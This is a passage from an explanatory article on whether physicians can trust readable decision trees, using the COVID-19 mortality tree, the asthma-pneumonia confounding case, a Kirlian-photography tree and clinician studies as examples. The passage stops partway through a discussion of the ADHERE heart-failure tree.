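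The problem is more severe in some datasets than in others. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) listed near-optimal trees whose leaves must have steadily lower risks along each path. The highest-risk patients tend to leave such a tree after one or two questions, so the last splits mostly sort lower-risk patients. In a dataset on reoffending, there were about 1,250 of these near-optimal trees on average, and the number varied widely between random divisions of the data. In a heart-disease dataset and a breast cancer dataset, there was only one.

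Part of the reason is that every leaf had to hold at least 5 per cent of the training cases. In the invented hospital that would be 20 patients, which would have ruled out the leaf of 12. But a Rashomon set with a single tree doesn't prove that the tree's last splits are real. All the candidates were judged on the same patients, and if a chance pattern in their data is strong enough, the best tree will include it and have no close rivals.

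## When have plausible rules misled?

A tree can fail even when a physician can explain every split in it, as a three-question tree for predicting death from COVID-19 did in 2020. In an older case, physicians rejected a misleading rule about asthma and pneumonia, but only because it contradicted what they knew. Kononenko argued for a map linking fingertips to organs partly because the root of a decision tree was recognisable.

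### A COVID-19 tree that made sense

In May 2020, Yan, Zhang and colleagues published *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. They worked from the records of 375 patients in Wuhan, of whom 174 had died, and reduced a large set of blood tests to one small tree:

```
Lactate dehydrogenase above 365 U/L?
|
|-- Yes: predict DEATH
|
|-- No: C-reactive protein above 41.2 mg/L?
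    |
    |-- No: predict SURVIVAL
    |
    |-- Yes: lymphocytes above 14.7% of white cells?
        |
        |-- Yes: predict SURVIVAL
        |
        |-- No: predict DEATH
```

Each variable the tree splits on affects the prediction in the direction a physician would expect. Damaged tissue releases lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation, and lymphocyte counts fall in severe COVID-19. A monotonicity constraint would therefore have changed nothing.

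Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy above 90 per cent and wrote that the tree could predict the outcome about ten days ahead. Their test group had 110 patients, 13 of whom died, so a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been 88 per cent accurate. Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk* quotes them as offering "a simple and intuitive clinical test" that could help crowded hospitals decide whom to treat first. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the work "a nice example of machine learning deconvoluting risk markers" in a post reproduced in Links Medicus' *LDH, Lymphocyte Count, and C-reactive protein can Predict Mortality in Covid-19* (2020).

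Other groups soon tested the tree on their own patients, which is called external validation. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) used 411 people admitted to a London hospital, 115 of whom died. The tree had an AUC of 0.58, the lowest of the ten models they tested for predicting death, while the patient's age alone had an AUC of 0.76. One weakness of this test is that the hospital had measured LDH in only 183 of the patients, so the researchers had to estimate the rest, but their results were similar when they left out patients with missing values. Another is that they list the tree as a points score, so they may not have reproduced its branches exactly.

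In *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022) applied the tree to published data from three countries. The French patients were in intensive care.

| Patients | Tree predicted death | Of these, died | Tree predicted survival | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, 344 | 182 | 144 (79%) | 162 | 152 (94%) |
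| Netherlands, 305 | 200 | 53 (27%) | 105 | 97 (92%) |
| France, 116 | 100 | 39 (39%) | 16 | 13 (81%) |

The counts are reconstructed. Chatterjee and colleagues label the percentages as sensitivity and specificity, but the percentages are consistent with the reported AUCs and patient numbers only if they are the share of each type of prediction that proved correct.

In the Netherlands, the tree correctly predicted the outcome for 150 of 305 patients, or 49 per cent. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 80 per cent. The tree identified 53 of the 61 patients who died, but it predicted death for two thirds of all the patients. A crowded hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have given priority to most patients.

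The tree seems to have done better in India. In *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues (2022) report that it correctly predicted death or survival for 88 per cent of 120 patients. They don't say how many of the 120 died, so it is hard to judge how good this result is. For severity of illness, which the tree was not designed to predict, the figure was 65 per cent.

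In 2021, Yan's group published a reply to one of the critical validations, *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021). In later work, the group still described the three measurements as accurate predictors of death. According to Asian Scientist, the group had written at the outset that researchers would need to repeat the procedure as more data came in. This is a fair defence of the method but a weaker defence of the printed tree, which is what a physician would have used.

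### Variables, thresholds and timing

A failed validation doesn't show which part of a tree was wrong. The three measurements might not predict death elsewhere, the thresholds might be in the wrong places, or the tree might depend on blood samples taken at a particular stage of the illness. The medians that Chatterjee and colleagues give for each country help to separate these explanations:

| | Wuhan | Netherlands | France |
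|---|---|---|---|
| LDH, died | 558 | 443 | 493 |
| LDH, survived | 251 | 314 | 389 |
| CRP, died | 113 | 107 | 146 |
| CRP, survived | 19 | 66 | 136 |
| Lymphocytes, died | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Lymphocytes, survived | 24% | 15% | 9% |

In all three countries, LDH was clearly higher in the patients who died. CRP and lymphocytes also differed between survivors and those who died in the Netherlands, though by less than in Wuhan. Neither differed in French intensive care, probably because almost everyone there was ill enough to have a high CRP and few lymphocytes. *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor*, from a Japanese registry, supports two of the three variables. It ranked LDH first and the share of lymphocytes second among laboratory values on the eighth day in hospital.

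The thresholds did much worse. More than half of the French survivors had an LDH above 365, so the root alone predicted that they would die. Half of the London patients whose LDH was measured had a value of 395 or more, yet only 28 per cent of all the London patients died. The typical Dutch survivor had a CRP well above the threshold of 41.2 and a lymphocyte share almost exactly at its threshold.

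Moving the thresholds would help only up to a point, because the LDH levels of patients who died and those who survived overlap more in the Netherlands than in Wuhan. In Wuhan, an LDH threshold of 420 would correctly flag three quarters of the patients who died and wrongly flag fewer than a quarter of the survivors. In the Netherlands, flagging three quarters of the patients who died would require a threshold of 351, which would also flag between a quarter and a half of the survivors.

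Part of the drop has a simpler cause, which is that deaths were rarer. In the Wuhan data the tree caught 94 per cent of deaths and cleared 80 per cent of survivors. If it had kept both figures in a group where 20 per cent die, as in the Netherlands, then

share of predicted deaths that come true = (0.2 × 0.94) / (0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 54%

The actual figure was 27 per cent, so the lower death rate explains about half of the fall from 79.

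The timing of the data is harder to assess. Yan and colleagues learned the tree from each patient's last blood sample, when the survivors were recovering and the others were often close to death. A hospital deciding whom to treat first has only the sample from admission, when many future survivors are still very ill. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, makes the related objection that the tree sorts patients into dead and alive but ignores how long each took to reach that outcome.

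But late samples cannot be the whole explanation, because LDH also separated the Wuhan patients well on arrival. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* describes a later tree grown from Wuhan admission samples. LDH was again at the root and sorted 87 per cent of the samples with over 96 per cent accuracy. Perhaps the hospitals there had admitted many people with mild illness, while European hospitals mostly admitted people who were already quite sick, but the data don't settle this.

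A model that learns new weights for the same variables can also perform poorly on new patients. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports a new model that used the three measurements with age and sex. Its AUC was 0.88 for early samples from a second group of patients and 0.60 in a third group. Models that are not trees have had the same problem. El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19*, tested four other models on 1,634 American veterans, and the AUCs fell from between 0.77 and 0.92 to between 0.63 and 0.72.

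A physician who recognised LDH in Yan's tree was therefore right that LDH mattered, but could not have known from medical training that 365 was the wrong threshold for London.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared several learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, in the hope that hospitals could safely treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern in 2015 with a different kind of readable model. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues cite it as a standard example of a model that contradicts medical evidence in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020).

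The pattern in the records was real. Physicians knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked well enough that fewer of them died than of other patients. This is confounding by treatment: a variable affects how physicians treat a patient, the treatment affects the outcome, and the records show only the combined result. Some invented figures show how it can reverse a risk:

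| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Would die with ordinary care | 20% | 12% |
| Would die with intensive care | 8% | 5% |
| Sent to intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Deaths in the records | 9.2% | 11.3% |

Asthma makes death more likely with either kind of care. The records still show a lower death rate for patients with asthma, because 90 per cent of them received the care with an 8 per cent death rate and only 10 per cent received the care with a 20 per cent death rate, which gives 9.2 per cent overall (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20). A program that predicts 9.2 per cent for these patients is correct as long as physicians keep treating them as before. If the hospital uses the prediction to send them home, they lose the care that kept their death rate low, and their risk rises to 20 per cent or more.

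External validation would probably not have exposed this rule. Physicians at other hospitals also know that asthma is dangerous and treat these patients early, so the rule would have predicted well there too. In this respect the asthma rule is worse than the COVID-19 tree, which failed in its first tests abroad.

Readers caught it because it was absurd. It is natural to take this as a success for readable models, and it was one. But the absurdity depended on how many patients physicians had sent to intensive care. If that share changes and everything else in the example stays the same, the records look like this:

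| Asthma patients sent to intensive care | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma | How asthma looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2% | 11.3% | Protective |
| 70% | 11.6% | 11.3% | Almost irrelevant |
| 50% | 14.0% | 11.3% | Somewhat dangerous |
| 10% | 18.8% | 11.3% | Very dangerous |

In the third row, a tree would label asthma a moderate risk, and a physician would agree. But the rule has the same fault as the one that everybody rejected, because it gives a risk of 14 per cent for patients whose risk would be 20 per cent without intensive care. In this example, asthma appears to lower risk only when physicians send more than about 72 per cent of asthma patients to intensive care. Below that share, the rule looks sensible even though it is still confounded.

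A monotonicity constraint would not fix the estimate, because the program would most likely leave asthma out. A patient with asthma would then get roughly the average risk of all patients, which is still far below 20 per cent.

Confounding can also exaggerate a danger that physicians already believe in. Suppose a hospital rarely gives intensive care to patients over 85, so more of them die than would with full treatment. A decision tree trained on the hospital's records learns that being over 85 is very dangerous, and no reader would object to that rule. If the hospital then uses the tree to decide who gets intensive care, it will withhold care from these patients, and their deaths will seem to confirm the rule.

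Nobody knows how many misleading rules of this kind are in use, because people usually notice a bad rule when it contradicts medical knowledge, and these rules don't. That check is also less reliable than the asthma case suggests. When Hegselmann and colleagues showed twelve hospital doctors parts of a readable model for predicting death in intensive care, the doctors disagreed about which parts contradicted medical knowledge.

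### A throat at the root

Kononenko's 2001 overview of machine learning in medicine includes a much stranger tree, based on Kirlian photography. In this technique, a strong electric field makes the gas around a fingertip glow, and a camera records the glow, or corona. A map that draws on traditional Chinese medicine divides each finger's corona into sectors and assigns each sector to an organ. The left little finger, for example, has sectors for the heart, a kidney and the small intestine. Kononenko acknowledges that there is no known physiological connection between fingertips and these organs in conventional medicine.

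To test the map, his team photographed all ten fingertips of 105 people and asked them about their health. Some had throat problems and the others reported no health problems. The team described each person by the areas of 75 sectors, and C4.5 learned trees to tell the two groups apart. In tenfold cross-validation the trees misclassified 14.5 per cent of people, compared with 47.6 per cent for always choosing the larger group.

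The root of most of the trees was a sector that the map assigns to the throat. Two of the 75 sectors belong to the throat, so Kononenko put the probability that one tree would have a throat sector at its root by chance at 2/75, or 2.7 per cent. The next most important sectors belonged to the jaw and the kidney. He counted both as further support, the jaw because it is near the throat and the kidney because Chinese medicine connects it to the throat. He concluded that the map "makes sense" and deserves study.

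The argument is worth examining because it has the same form as a physician's approval of a tree with urea at the root. Both are based on a program picking the variable an expert would have picked, without being given any knowledge of the subject.

The throat's appearance in several trees is little more evidence than its appearance in one, because any two of the trees were trained on groups that shared eight ninths of their members.

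The figure of 2/75 also holds only if every sector has an equal chance of reaching the root when the map is false. That would be true if the sectors differed only by random noise, but the trees were far too accurate for that, so something did distinguish the two groups of people. According to Kononenko, moisture, dust, the gas and the distance between finger and electrode all affect the glow. If more of the people with throat trouble came in on damp winter days, or had a fever and sweaty hands, the whole corona might change. The root would then be whichever sector showed the change most clearly, perhaps because of where it lies on the finger. This would be confounding again, with the weather or sweat in place of intensive care.

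The chance of a match also depends on what counts as one. Kononenko would presumably have accepted the jaw or the kidney at the root too. If ten organs have some accepted link to the throat, in one tradition or the other, and each has two sectors, the chance of a match at the root is 20/75, or 27 per cent. The chance of at least one match among the three most important sectors is 61 per cent. The group also ran several experiments of this type. If it ran ten, even the strict standard of 2/75 would give a 24 per cent chance of at least one success by luck.

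Even if 2/75 is exactly right, it is the probability of a throat at the root if the map is false, not the probability that the map is false. If a true map would always put the throat at the root, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the map by 75/2, or 37.5. Someone who first gave the map one chance in 10,000 should now give it about one in 270. With the looser standard of 20/75, the odds rise less than fourfold.

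The group's other results suggest that its methods produced positive findings rather easily. Kononenko reports that coronas improved after people drank tap water from a glass that an inventor had "coded" with information, but did not improve significantly after they drank from an ordinary glass. He also reports that special T-shirts improved coronas, and that two "energetic" devices protected them from mobile phones while a fake device did not. He says that conventional science regards some of this as nonsense. If the same approach supports claims that are almost certainly false, the probability of finding a throat at the root of the tree, even with a false map, is much higher than 2/75.

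The group could have run a better test without difficulty. It could have fixed the list of acceptable matches in advance, photographed everyone under the same conditions, and compared people with throat complaints to people with knee or stomach complaints rather than to healthy people. It could then have checked whether each complaint's own sector appeared at the root of the tree more often than it would under a randomly shuffled map.

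### What a recognisable structure is evidence for

A familiar variable at the top of a tree is good evidence that the program has picked up something connected with the outcome, provided that the reader's belief in the variable has support from elsewhere. It says very little about where the threshold should be, or about what would happen if physicians changed the treatment. Those faults show up only with other information:

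| Rule | Would tests at other hospitals expose the fault? | What else would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tree | Yes, and they did | Testing on admission samples |
| Asthma lowers the risk | Not where physicians treat asthma patients early | Records of who received intensive care |
| Asthma raises the risk, but by too little | Not where physicians treat asthma patients early | Records of who received intensive care |
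| Throat sector at the root | Only if the photographs don't share the same bias | People with other complaints, and a map fixed in advance |

The second and third rows have identical entries, but only the second rule would have made anyone look up the records. To guard against the third, a physician has to ask whether the variable changed how staff treated the patient, even when the split is familiar.

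## Do physicians notice errors in rules they can read?

Physicians sometimes notice errors in rules they can read, mostly when a rule obviously contradicts what they know, as the asthma rule did. But in most experiments, seeing a model's reasoning has made clinicians more confident without making them much better at rejecting its mistakes. Few of these experiments used decision trees. Many used heat maps or charts of each variable's influence, which are harder to check than a written rule, so the results may underestimate how well physicians catch errors in trees.

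### Explanations of wrong predictions

Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians about an imaginary risk calculator, and 88 per cent preferred its output with an explanation. The type of explanation made no difference to what they intended to do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that the survey never asked whether the physicians would accept a less accurate calculator in exchange for an explanation.

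Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each of them saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, and a random half also saw explanations, in the form of images. Without any help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

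| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of harm, and the explanations did not significantly reduce it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have undone some of the harm but not all of it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had to work out from a highlighted patch of bone that the model was using the patient's age. A tree would have shown "over 80" as a split, and more clinicians might have objected to that.

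*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more realistic test. Intensive-care physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis, prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and received safe or unsafe advice from a computer. They looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but not noticeably longer at the explanations that came with it. They seem to have noticed the problem from the advice itself.

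### Reviewing a whole model

A physician who reviews a tree before a hospital adopts it has a different task from one who is treating a patient. Hegselmann and colleagues, whose twelve doctors disagreed about a readable model that predicted death in intensive care, designed their study as such a review. The model added up separate contributions to the risk, and each doctor studied eight graphs showing how the risk changed with one measurement, such as breathing rate, or with two together. The researchers had picked four graphs that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

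The doctors could read the graphs. They correctly judged 83 per cent of yes-or-no statements about the graphs, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and did about equally well on both kinds. Specialists got 89 per cent right and residents 78 per cent. When asked how sure they were that they understood a graph, the doctors gave a median answer of "certain".

The doctors disagreed when asked which graphs they would keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards, with some willing to keep most of the graphs and treat the predictions with caution, and others willing to keep only what matched their own knowledge. The low score therefore doesn't prove that anyone overlooked a contradiction, but it does mean that if a hospital asked one doctor to choose which graphs to remove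 from such a model, the result would depend heavily on which doctor it asked.

### Nail fungus and diabetes

The closest thing to a physician catching an error low in a tree comes from Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*. Using data on 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 382 variables each, they trained a random forest to predict which patients would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes at their next visit. The forest had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary decision tree, but nobody could read it.

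They therefore extracted a tree that imitates the forest. Their program grows the tree one split at a time:

1. Invent 1,000 patients who fit the answers given so far on a path, with realistic combinations of values.
2. Ask the forest to classify them.
3. Choose the split that best separates the forest's two answers.

The program can generate as many artificial patients as it needs, so the last splits of an extracted tree do not have the usual shortage of data and describe the forest fairly reliably. The forest may still be wrong about real patients, because it was trained on only about 48 people with diabetes.

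Three physicians first heard how the researchers had built the forest and found the approach reasonable. They then saw the tree, which began sensibly with age and high cholesterol. Further down, it predicted a high risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol and no recent pre-operative examination. But the prediction changed to low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain, blood in the urine or a prescription for arthritis.

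The physicians were surprised. None of the four findings is known to protect against diabetes, and nail fungus is more common in people who have it. They argued that more diagnoses generally mean poorer health. Bastani and colleagues checked the data and found that the pattern was real. It also appeared in a tree for a second provider, where chest pain, muscle pain and an antidepressant lowered the predicted risk of a similar group.

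The physicians then suggested frequent visits as a cause. A patient with many diagnoses sees a physician often, and a physician who often sees someone over 50 with high cholesterol will probably recommend changes that help prevent diabetes. To test this, Bastani and colleagues looked at such patients in the records of 375 other providers. Diabetes was more common among those with no visits in the past year than among those with one, but after the first visit it became more common as the number of visits rose.

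That fits the physicians' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the records didn't show who had received preventive advice. Alternatively, people who see a physician only when they feel ill may be more likely to receive a new diagnosis. If the physicians were right, the forest had the same fault as the asthma rule, and a provider that relied on it might withdraw preventive help from the patients whom that help had protected.

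This is good evidence that physicians can find a serious error by reading the lower part of a tree. A list of the most important variables would not have revealed the error, because none of the variables in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with diabetes among all patients (0.008), but the correlation was −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

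However, there was no comparison group, and nobody counted the errors that the physicians missed. The error they noticed was also conspicuous, with four findings in a row pointing the wrong way. If nail fungus had raised the predicted risk, the physicians would probably have accepted the link, even if it had been an accident of the data.

The same three physicians reacted quite differently to another odd split in the same session. In the second provider's tree, among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the younger ones had the higher predicted risk. The physicians found this interesting and suggested several explanations. For example, high cholesterol is unusual in young people, so it might signal a more dangerous course of disease, or physicians might press older patients harder to take preventive measures. Bastani and colleagues write that they cannot be certain of the cause, and they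 report no test of these explanations. By contrast, the physicians had investigated the earlier surprising part of a tree, and their explanation for it was checked against data.

### Clinician studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by showing clinicians the case first, then adding the prediction, and then the explanation.

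*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with images the model had learned from. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses, and their choices were compared with those of an expert panel. The explanations listed the ten facts about the patient that had most influenced the recommended dose. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a third study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.

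| Task | No model | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a fetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Brain scans, correct answers | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all three studies, the explanation brought a small further improvement that was not statistically significant. The studies were too small to rule out a useful effect, and practice may account for part of the improvement because the explanation always came last.

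Individual results also differed widely from the averages. Some of Nicolson and colleagues' participants did worse with explanations than without them, and neither experience nor attitude to AI predicted who would. Participants seemed to know whether the explanations had helped them, because those who called the explanations helpful were mostly those whose estimates had improved. Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were or ignored it when it was less accurate. This happened in 66 per cent of cases without explanations and 69 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant.

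Clinicians' confidence rose more consistently than their accuracy. In the study by He and colleagues, clinicians rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 without help, 7.8 with a recommended dose and 8.5 with an explanation. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that shows a patient's risk over time and the findings behind it. The clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians spent more effort challenging the system's reasoning, while junior clinicians mainly used it to organise their own.

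One recent study did include trees. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia whether they agreed with predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Every prediction came with three explanations: a network diagram, a chart of each variable's influence, and a small decision tree fitted to similar patients. Each clinician saw ten patients. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were.

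Five of the ten predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of all ten. They must therefore have accepted at least 3.6 of the wrong ones on average, or 72 per cent. Two clinicians thought aloud, and both agreed with nine of the ten predictions, so each accepted at least four wrong ones. Both spent longest on the tree, over 30 seconds compared with 17 for the chart. One of them, an emergency physician, liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts in his head.

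These figures probably exaggerate how gullible the clinicians were. "Wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of the wrong cases were borderline. The five correct predictions always came first, which gave the clinicians a reason to trust the rest. Because nobody judged the cases without explanations or with the tree alone, the study can't show whether the tree helped or hurt.

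He and colleagues planted errors in the explanations. For ten patients, they kept the recommended dose but shuffled the reasons, so that one fact might appear with another's weight and direction. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons made medical sense, and the clinicians received no warning. The system's benefit, measured by a score that combines accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for clinicians with one to three years of experience.

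Clinicians who recognised that the reasons were nonsense and ignored them should have done as well as with the dose alone. The drop may have occurred because some clinicians believed the false reasons, or because others noticed them and lost faith in a good recommendation. We can't tell which from a score that combines accuracy with confidence.

While the same system was being developed, three experts reviewed its explanations, and the engineers added constraints to bring them closer to medical knowledge. The share of the experts' own top reasons that appeared among the program's top ten rose from 59 to 81 per cent. The constraints changed only the explanations, not the network that calculates the dose. In one example, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin from 6 units to 3. The original explanation counted this as a reason to give less insulin, and the revised one counted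 it as a reason to give more. If the network was reacting wrongly to that pattern, the revision hid the error from the people who might have caught it. A tree that makes its own predictions doesn't have this problem, because the splits that physicians read are the ones that produce the predictions.

However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also lists that study among three that found over-reliance or a related bias.

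### Why readers miss errors

Experiments with the general public suggest some reasons why physicians might miss errors in rules they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had online workers estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some workers saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict. But for unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula's price was far too high, and workers who could see the formula corrected it less, probably because they had more to take in. A physician comparing test results with thresholds may likewise miss what is unusual about the patient.

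People also overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked volunteers to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then to write out step by step how each one works. The volunteers then rated their understanding lower. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. A tree with a familiar variable like urea at the root could easily produce the same illusion, and a physician who approves of the tree may never try to explain the potassium split.

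To notice a faulty last rule, physicians must also work out which patients reach it, and people find this difficult. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with some training in data analysis similar questions about a tree and a decision list. Many of the students kept applying later rules in the list after an earlier one had already settled the case. On one such question, 65 per cent were right with the list, compared with 91 per cent on a similar question about the tree. Drawing the branches helps readers avoid this mistake, which may also explain why the education rule in the dementia study could look harmless.

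*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2021) covers the psychology of such mistakes. It discusses confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. A reader who agrees with the first splits of a tree may read the rest less critically. It also discusses insensitivity to sample size, which is especially relevant to a tree's last splits.

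In a classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 has more days when over 60 per cent of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital does, because the proportion of boys varies more in small groups. It happens there on about 15 per cent of days, compared with 7 per cent in the larger hospital. Most people answer that there is no difference.

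The same puzzle arises with the leaf of 12 patients. Suppose potassium has nothing to do with death, and every patient who reaches the potassium question has a 40 per cent risk of dying. Among 12 such patients, the chance of three or fewer deaths is 23 per cent, so a leaf labelled "25 per cent" or lower would not be unusual. Among 120 such patients, the chance of 30 or fewer deaths is less than one in 1,000. A reader with this bias would trust the two leaves equally, as the people who compared film rules seem to have done.

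In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more health professionals strongly agreed that they needed to know the model's uncertainty than any other item, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a printed tree, the number of patients in a leaf is often the only sign of uncertainty, and some trees omit it.

### The experiment that is missing

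We know of no experiment in which researchers gave physicians a tree with sound upper splits and a faulty last split and counted how many noticed the error. The diabetes case comes closest, but it had three physicians, no comparison group and an error that nobody had planted.

Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could take a database with tens of thousands of patients, learn many trees from samples of 400, and use all the remaining patients to find out which last splits hold up. A separate panel of physicians, who had not seen the outcomes, would rate how plausible each split is. The researchers would then choose trees with the same sound top and four kinds of last split:

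| | Holds in new patients | Fails in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Keep | Reject |
| Puzzling | Keep | Reject |

The experiment needs all four kinds of split. A physician who rejects every puzzling split and keeps every plausible one will catch some real errors, but will also reject puzzling splits that are right and keep plausible ones that are wrong. With equal numbers of each kind, that physician makes the correct choice half the time, which is no better than chance. If the experiment planted only absurd errors, the same physician would look perfect.

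Participants would first say whether they would use the tree and what they would change, without any hint of a fault. They would then name the split they trust least. A random half would see the number of patients in each leaf, to test whether physicians use it. Another random half would estimate each patient's risk before seeing the tree, because *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people who form their own judgement first rely less on a computer's advice.

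The researchers would also have to pick patients who reach the last split. In the invented hospital only one patient in ten reaches that split, the potassium question, so a physician who tried the tree on ten random patients would have a 35 per cent chance of never seeing it. In ordinary practice nobody selects the cases, so physicians might use a tree with a faulty last split for a long time before it affected a patient they remembered.

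If 30 per cent of physicians noticed a faulty split without patient numbers and 45 per cent noticed it with them, a study would need about 160 physicians in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most of the recent studies had far fewer, with eight to 16 clinicians, but Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than this.

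## Which learned trees have physicians used in practice?

Physicians have had access to at least four learned trees, which cover heart failure, cancers that have spread to the brain, chest pain and emergency surgery. The ones physicians adopted were easy to use and backed by a professional body. Physicians largely ignored the chest-pain protocol, although it had been as accurate as they were in thousands of patients. Nobody has good figures on how often physicians use any of the four.

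### Heart failure

The heart-failure tree looks a lot like the one from the invented hospital. Gregg Fonarow and colleagues published it in *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in acutely decompensated heart failure* (2005), using ADHERE, a registry of 263 American hospitals. They gave CART 39 variables from 33,046 hospital stays for suddenly worsening heart failure, and the program used three of them to predict death in hospital:

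```
Blood urea nitrogen 43 mg/dL or more?
|
|-- No (2.7% died): systolic pressure below 115 mmHg?
|   |
|   |-- No: 2.1% died, about 20,800 stays
|   |
|   |-- Yes: 5.5% died, about 4,100 stays
|
|-- Yes (9.0% died): systolic pressure below 115 mmHg?
    |
    |-- No: 6.4% died, about 5,100 stays
    |
    |-- Yes (15.3% died): creatinine 2.75 mg/dL or more?
        |
        |-- No: 12.4% died, about 1,400 stays
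        |
        |-- Yes: 21.9% died, about 600 stays
```

(American laboratories report urea as blood urea nitrogen. A value of 43 mg/dL corresponds to a urea of about 15 mmol/L.)

The tree gave similar results for the registry's next 32,229 stays. Although the "low risk" group has the lowest death rate, it is so large that it contains about a third of all the deaths, compared with about a tenth in the group with the highest rate.

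A last split can have strong evidence behind it if enough patients reach it. About 2,000 patients reached the last split on creatinine, and its chi-squared is about 30, compared with 1.6 for the potassium split in the invented tree. A search through 1,000 useless candidates would produce a value as high as creatinine's less than once in 10,000 searches.

A cardiologist can explain part of the tree. High urea can reflect poor blood flow as well as failing kidneys, while creatinine depends more on the kidneys. Among patients with high urea and low blood pressure, those with high creatinine are the ones whose kidneys are failing, so it makes sense that more of them die.

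It is harder to explain why creatinine appears nowhere else in the tree. Urea and creatinine tend to rise together, so few patients with low urea would have a creatinine of 2.75, and the program may have had little to split. That can't explain its absence for the 5,100 patients with high urea and preserved pressure, since many of them must have had a high creatinine. Perhaps creatinine matters less in this group because more of them have had stable kidney disease and high blood pressure for years. Or perhaps the split narrowly missed whatever limit stopped the tree from growing. The printed tree would look the same either way, which was Marshall's complaint about trees in general. A physician therefore can't conclude from it that a creatinine of 3 is harmless in someone with a systolic pressure of 120. Anyone with access to the registry could check by comparing death rates at high and low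 creatinine in that group.

The root has held up better abroad than the risks in the leaves. Wajsbrot, Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Avaliação da Acurácia do Escore ADHERE em uma Coorte Brasileira*, tested the tree on 304 patients at a university hospital in Brazil:

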